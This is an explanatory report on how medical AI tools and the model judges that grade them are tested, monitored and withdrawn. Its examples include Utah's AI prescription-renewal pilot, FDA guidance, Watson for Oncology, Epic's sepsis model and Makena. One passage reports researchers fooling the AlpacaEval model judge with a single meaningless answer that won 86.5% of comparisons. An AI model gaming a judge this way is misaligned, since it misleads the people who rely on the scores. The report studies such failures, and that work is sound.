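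In a more independent check, ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing renewals for the state, according to Nonalgorithmic, which relays an investigation that the radio station KUER published in October. They have flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns in cases where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Without the number reviewed, we can't calculate a rate, but the finding fits poorly with a company claim of 97% agreement and no adverse events. Both can be true, since a bad renewal doesn't always hurt the patient, or not soon enough for anyone to notice.

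### Who can stop the pilot

The Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which Doctronic loses its protection from enforcement, but the medical board can't end it. In a letter of April 20, 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension and complained that they had heard of it only after launch. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that the board's role is advisory and that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and it describes the medical specialists the Office had consulted before launch. But five AI specialists, none of them a physician, formally oversee the program, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

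The board's concern about the medicines had some merit. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and proposed stricter checks for blood thinners and steroids. It says the approved list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on that list. Nonalgorithmic notes that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, needs blood tests too.

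The same memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records, but not require it for renewal. The Office argues that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with as little information, and that a strict rule would exclude the people with no regular doctor whom the pilot is supposed to help. This is a reasonable argument for allowing an experiment but a weak one for removing the physicians, because the Office concedes that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are. The American College of Physicians wants independently validated evidence before any move to autonomous renewals.

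In early July, physicians were still reviewing every refill, and the company expected to automate the process fully soon. By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. The service was still open in November. Under the agreement, the pilot lasts 12 months from signing, which would have taken it to October 2026, and it can be extended once by up to a year. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* instead counts the 12 months from the launch in January.

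Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment to include pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). One of the new permissions lets an AI system issue initial prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026).

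## How health care accepts and withdraws tools and measures

Utah let Doctronic's chatbot start renewing prescriptions without setting a minimum for how often physicians had to agree with it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific requirement for software that spots tumors on scans. It regulates such software as a medical device, and a company that wants to sell it generally has to show that clinicians read scans better with the software than without it.

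### Testing a diagnostic device

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how to test software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The guidance isn't binding, but FDA rules require makers of some of these products, including those that look for breast cancer or lung nodules, to show that the software improves clinicians' performance. The guidance doesn't cover software that makes a diagnosis or decides which scans a radiologist should read first.

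The manufacturer first states the software's intended use: which abnormality it is meant to detect, in which patients, and who will use it. The intended use determines what the test must include. For example, if the software is meant to find polyps of all sizes, the test must include polyps of all sizes and readers with the same kind of training as the future users.

The test cases must be independent of those used to develop the software. A manufacturer can take consecutive patients from several hospitals. If the disease is rare, the manufacturer can add patients who have it or cases that clinicians find difficult. But the FDA advises against choosing cases by how well the software handles them.

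Each case needs a reference standard, which can be a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later scan or the opinion of clinicians, whom FDA calls "truthers" in this role. The manufacturer should report how many truthers it used, their qualifications and instructions, and how it combined their opinions. Disagreement among the truthers should also widen the margin of error. Follow-up matters most for patients who seem healthy, because without it a tumor that everyone missed on the first scan would count as a correct "no tumor".

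The experts who set a study's reference standard can't also serve as its readers, who interpret the cases. But in studies of model judges, the same experts often supply both the reference standard and the human scores that the judge has to match.

In the reader study, several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. If the software is meant as a second opinion, they read each scan without the software's marks and then look at them. If the software is meant to show its marks from the start, they read the cases in two sessions at least four weeks apart, so that they don't remember the cases. Half the cases have marks in the first session, and the other half have them in the second.

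Suppose a typical radiologist in such a study gets these results.

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer called back for more tests | 78 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Healthy patients called back | 40 of 200 | 46 of 200 |

Sensitivity, here the share of cancer patients called back, rises from 78% to 84%, while specificity, the share of healthy patients not called back, falls from 80% to 77%. The radiologist may have become better at telling the two groups apart, or only more willing to call people back. FDA therefore recommends that readers also rate how suspicious each case looks. The manufacturer can use these ratings to calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an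 AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives an AUC of 1.

The trade-off also depends on the study's mix of patients. In the example, the software seems to cause one more false alarm for each extra cancer it finds. But if only 100 of 10,000 people screened had cancer, it would find 6 more cancers and call back 297 more healthy people, or about 50 for each extra cancer.

FDA also worries about manufacturers reusing test cases, because software can become tuned to them even if nobody trains on them directly. It prefers new cases whenever the algorithm has changed. A manufacturer that wants to reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each one appears, log every access and show developers only summary results. It should also report results on old and new cases separately, since a gap can reveal tuning. A public benchmark loses most of these protections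 once its questions are online.

A reader study tests the clinician and the software together, though it doesn't show whether patients live longer. Most agreement studies of model judges evaluate only the tool's answers.

### Software outside the device rules

Many AI tools for clinicians never undergo such a test. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Faruq and Deoras (2026) describe the four conditions for exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines. It must also support a health professional's judgment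 without replacing it, and let that person review the basis for each recommendation.

The January 2026 version relaxed the third condition. Software that gives one specific recommendation still counts as a device, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could cover a program that suggests a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history, but not one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, because a clinician in a hurry is more likely to follow the prediction without checking it.

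FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). They note that the commissioner presented the changes as promoting AI innovation, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. The next day, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

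A US version of AI Consult, the Kenyan tool that comments on clinicians' notes, might therefore reach patients without FDA review, at least for advice that isn't urgent. A hospital using it would then have to decide what evidence is good enough, and a model judge's ratings would be the cheapest to collect. This exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so it doesn't apply to tools that advise patients directly, such as the Mayo Clinic's AIVA.

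### What FDA has written about model judges

FDA has no finished policy on generative AI in devices. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on developing and managing AI devices in general (Al-Faruque, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, 2025). In August 2025, it explained how manufacturers can agree on planned updates with the agency in advance, so that they don't need a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). In August 2026, it released a discussion paper on generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a statement of the evidence FDA expects.

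The paper's main idea is to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses physicians. A manufacturer would first test the finished product on benchmarks covering clinical knowledge, safety and communication. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device in a hospital with its output hidden from staff, or by having clinicians review real cases. For some devices, this confirmation would mean a prospective study.

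The people who grade the benchmark answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes FDA as writing that this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, a consultancy that builds such tests for manufacturers, concludes that FDA would accept a model judge if the judge is independent, qualified in the field and validated against a sample graded by people.

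That is a lot to infer from one sentence. The quoted words set a condition for using a model judge but don't commit FDA to accepting its verdicts, and Innolitics seems to have added the check against human graders itself. No regulator appears to have adopted terms for accepting a model judge's verdicts as evidence for a device. The independence condition alone would rule out some of the judges described earlier. For example, the judge that graded AIVA ran on the same Google model as AIVA, so it would presumably not qualify.

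The paper also leaves open what score a device would need. For questions with no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a median clinician. These could be very different standards when clinicians disagree. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticizes the paper for not discussing how manufacturers should set their acceptance criteria. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington adds that the paper doesn't match levels of evidence to levels of risk, and expects formal policy to take months or years. The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

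In the meantime, FDA may set precedents by clearing individual products. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 FDA cleared an UpDoc device in which a language model handles the conversation while fixed rules make the clinical decisions. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc's product wasn't yet on sale, or if only its fixed rules count as regulated.

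FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring options as repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for declining performance. According to Innolitics, FDA asks whether software agents could do some of this monitoring.

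There is a good case for this trade, because a study done before launch tests one version of a product that may soon change. But the trade works only if monitoring finds failures. If a manufacturer used the same unreliable judge before and after launch, it would miss the same dangers both times. Lenz also points out that FDA has long said it could accept such trades for devices but has been reluctant to do so.

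### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology shows that agreement with experts can establish little. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the software to use a patient's details to sort possible cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hospitals tested it mainly by concordance, the share of patients for whom its suggestions matched the decision of the hospital's own tumor board.

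One of the best results came from Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared the software with the hospital's tumor board on 638 breast cancers and reported 93% concordance, counting treatments that Watson listed only "for consideration" as matches. Concordance with the board's original decisions was 73%. It rose to 93% after the board reviewed the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, without knowing Watson's answer, and changed many of its decisions.

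The board took a second look because some of the original decisions were two years old and new treatments had appeared. But it reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, so the agreement rate could rise but not fall. Doctronic's 97% may have the same problem.

Results elsewhere varied widely. In *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found 96% concordance for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer. The health news site STAT reported in 2017 that a hospital in Copenhagen had dropped the software after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. Low concordance doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, because Chinese hospitals treated stomach cancer differently from American ones. For the same reason, high concordance mostly showed that a hospital treated patients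 much as the New York specialists did.

In 2018, STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. Its trainers had relied on small numbers of invented patients, only 106 for ovarian cancer. In one example, a man with lung cancer was bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. He was apparently a test case, not a real patient.

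Hospitals stopped using Watson for Oncology one by one, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The FDA had never approved the software, so the agency had no approval to withdraw. No published trial seems to have shown whether patients did better or worse with it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, also sold them a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes. Epic told hospitals the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, but hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about its accuracy.

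In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

| Measure | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model missed | 67% |
| Stays with at least one alert | 18% |
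| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 12% |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model caught and clinicians had not treated in time | 7% |

The last figure matters most to a hospital, because a warning is of little use if the patient is already receiving antibiotics. Clinicians would have had to check about eight patients for each one who developed sepsis, even if they responded only to a patient's first alert.

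Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Tuning can change the number of alerts, but it can't do much to improve the AUC of 0.63, which summarizes the model's performance across all thresholds. Epic had also defined sepsis partly by billing codes when it developed the model, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria.

A later Michigan study suggests another reason for the gap. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only those from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only the scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood test for infection, the model did little better than chance. Some of its apparent predictive ability had come from clinicians'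 orders, which show that they already suspect sepsis. A model judge can similarly appear more accurate than it is if its prompt contains hints of what the experts decided.

In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Epic acted after outside researchers found the problem and the press reported it. No regulator forced the change, though FDA's decision-support guidance treats sepsis alerts as devices because they give a specific and urgent warning.

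### Makena and the duty to confirm

FDA uses a more formal procedure for drugs. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, it can approve a drug for a serious condition based on the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. This standard is much weaker than Prentice's criteria. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

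Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. Birth before 37 weeks served as a surrogate for the baby's health. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | FDA grants accelerated approval |
| March 2019 | The company announces that the confirmatory trial has failed |
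| October 2019 | FDA's advisers vote 9–7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | FDA's drug center proposes withdrawal |
| October 2022 | After a public hearing, advisers vote 14–1 for withdrawal |
| March 2023 | The company offers to withdraw the drug gradually |
| April 2023 | FDA withdraws approval of Makena and its generic copies, with immediate effect |

The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women. Serious complications affected 5.6% of babies in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group. The drug also failed to reproduce its earlier effect on the surrogate, as 23% of the women who received it and 22% of those given the placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether preventing early births would have helped the babies.

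The company argued that the second trial had recruited women at lower risk, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, and that Makena might still help those at higher risk in the United States. That was possible, but the company had no trial showing it. Women kept receiving the injections for four years after that trial failed. A law passed in December 2022 lets FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, makes companies report progress every six months and gives FDA a faster way to withdraw a drug.

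### What withdrawal requires

The FDA could remove Makena from the market because it had approved the drug for a specific use, required the company to keep testing it, and had grounds to act when a trial failed. The FDA also had the legal power to end sales, and it publicly told doctors to stop prescribing the drug. The Epic model had few of these safeguards, and benchmarks graded by model judges usually have even fewer.

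AlpacaEval is a useful comparison because its maintainers corrected it. A model judge compares a chatbot's answers with a standard model's, and the score is how often the chatbot wins. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that the judge's bias toward long answers distorted the scores. The same model won 23% of comparisons when told to be brief and 64% when told to be wordy. The researchers added a statistical correction for length, which narrowed the range to 42–52%.

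The corrected version had a worse weakness. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues wrote one meaningless text to confuse the judge and submitted it as the answer to every question, and it won 86.5% of comparisons.

| | Makena | Epic sepsis model | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Preventing another premature birth | Early warning of sepsis | Ranking chatbots |
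| Duty to monitor | The company had to run another trial | Left to each hospital | None |
| Trigger for action | The trial fails | None agreed in advance | None agreed in advance |
| Who can act | FDA | Epic or the hospital | The maintainers |
| Notice to users | A public, legally binding decision | A journal article and press reports | A new version and a paper |

At least one answer key has also been corrected. In 2024, the AI company Inflection found that nearly a quarter of the reasoning, mathematics and coding items in the 2023 chat benchmark by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had wrong reference answers or flawed questions. It released a corrected version, but anyone could still use the old one.

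It is hard to find a benchmark that its owner retired because the model judge was wrong, and none of the professional benchmarks described earlier is a clear case. Developers usually drop a benchmark when leading models all score near the top, so users can't infer from its retirement that earlier scores were unsound. A vendor can therefore keep advertising an old score after researchers have found a serious fault in the judge.

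The owner of a medical benchmark could fix much of this cheaply. It could state which decisions the scores are meant to support, have experts recheck a sample of the model judge's verdicts every few months, and publish in advance how low agreement can fall before it suspends the ranking. It would also need to mark the old scores as withdrawn wherever it publishes them. These steps would not bind vendors, but a hospital could refuse to consider a withdrawn score.

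### Rechecking a judge in a hospital

A hospital that uses its own model judge has an advantage over a benchmark's owner because it can switch the judge off. It also has some official advice. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. They recommend that hospitals keep monitoring AI tools after introducing them, most closely where a tool influences care, and report safety problems. In its 2025 guidance on AI programs that write up consultations, NHS England also expects monitoring after launch. This advice is general, so a hospital has to work out for itself how to test a model judge.

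An organization that uses a model judge to check an AI tool can keep a fixed set of the tool's past answers, labeled by experts, and run the judge on them regularly. Innolitics asked FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a fixed test every night would be enough to detect a cloud vendor changing a model without notice. If the judge's verdicts on the fixed set change by more than they normally do between runs, the judge has probably changed. If those verdicts stay the same but the judge starts rejecting more of the current answers, the tool may have become worse or patients may be asking different questions. Experts then need to review the current answers to find out which.

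When a vendor announces a new version of the judge, the hospital can compare it with the old one using few expert labels. Suppose both versions give pass-or-fail verdicts on 1,000 recent answers and disagree on 60. On the other 940, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the 60. Experts need to label only those 60, without knowing which version gave which verdict.

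| Verdicts | Experts find acceptable | Experts find unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge rejects, new judge passes | 33 | 12 | 45 |
| Old judge passes, new judge rejects | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The new judge is right on 33 + 7 = 40 of these answers and the old one on 20, so the new judge is two percentage points more accurate over all 1,000. But it passes 12 unsafe answers that the old judge rejected and rejects only 7 that the old judge passed, so five more unsafe answers would reach patients. The update might suit a hospital that uses the judge to track the tool's average score, but one that uses it to block unsafe answers should probably refuse it.

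These 60 labels don't reveal the unsafe answers that both versions pass. To estimate how many there are, the hospital also needs labels on a random sample of the remaining 940, which must be fairly large if unsafe answers are rare. Measuring a catch rate of about 90% to within six points takes around 100 bad answers. At AIVA's error rate, experts would find that many by reading about 360 randomly chosen answers, but if only 5% of answers were bad, they would have to read 2,000. Reading that many for each update isn't realistic. The hospital could instead ask its vendor for advance notice of changes and the right to stay on the old version for a while, as Innolitics advises device makers to do.

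Changes in the patients need a separate check because they can make the judge less accurate even if no one has updated it. In April 2020, as COVID-19 patients arrived, the Epic model produced so many spurious alerts that the University of Michigan's hospital turned it off, according to Finlayson and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. A separate study of 24 hospitals found that sepsis alerts rose by 43% at the start of the pandemic even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

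Suppose a hospital's judge has been tested only on adults' messages. The hospital then opens a children's clinic, and children account for 5% of messages. A random sample of 200 answers would include only about ten about children, too few to reveal a problem with children's doses. The hospital should sample the children's answers separately and have pediatric staff label them. Until then, a clinician can read each of those answers before it goes out, regardless of how the judge rates it.
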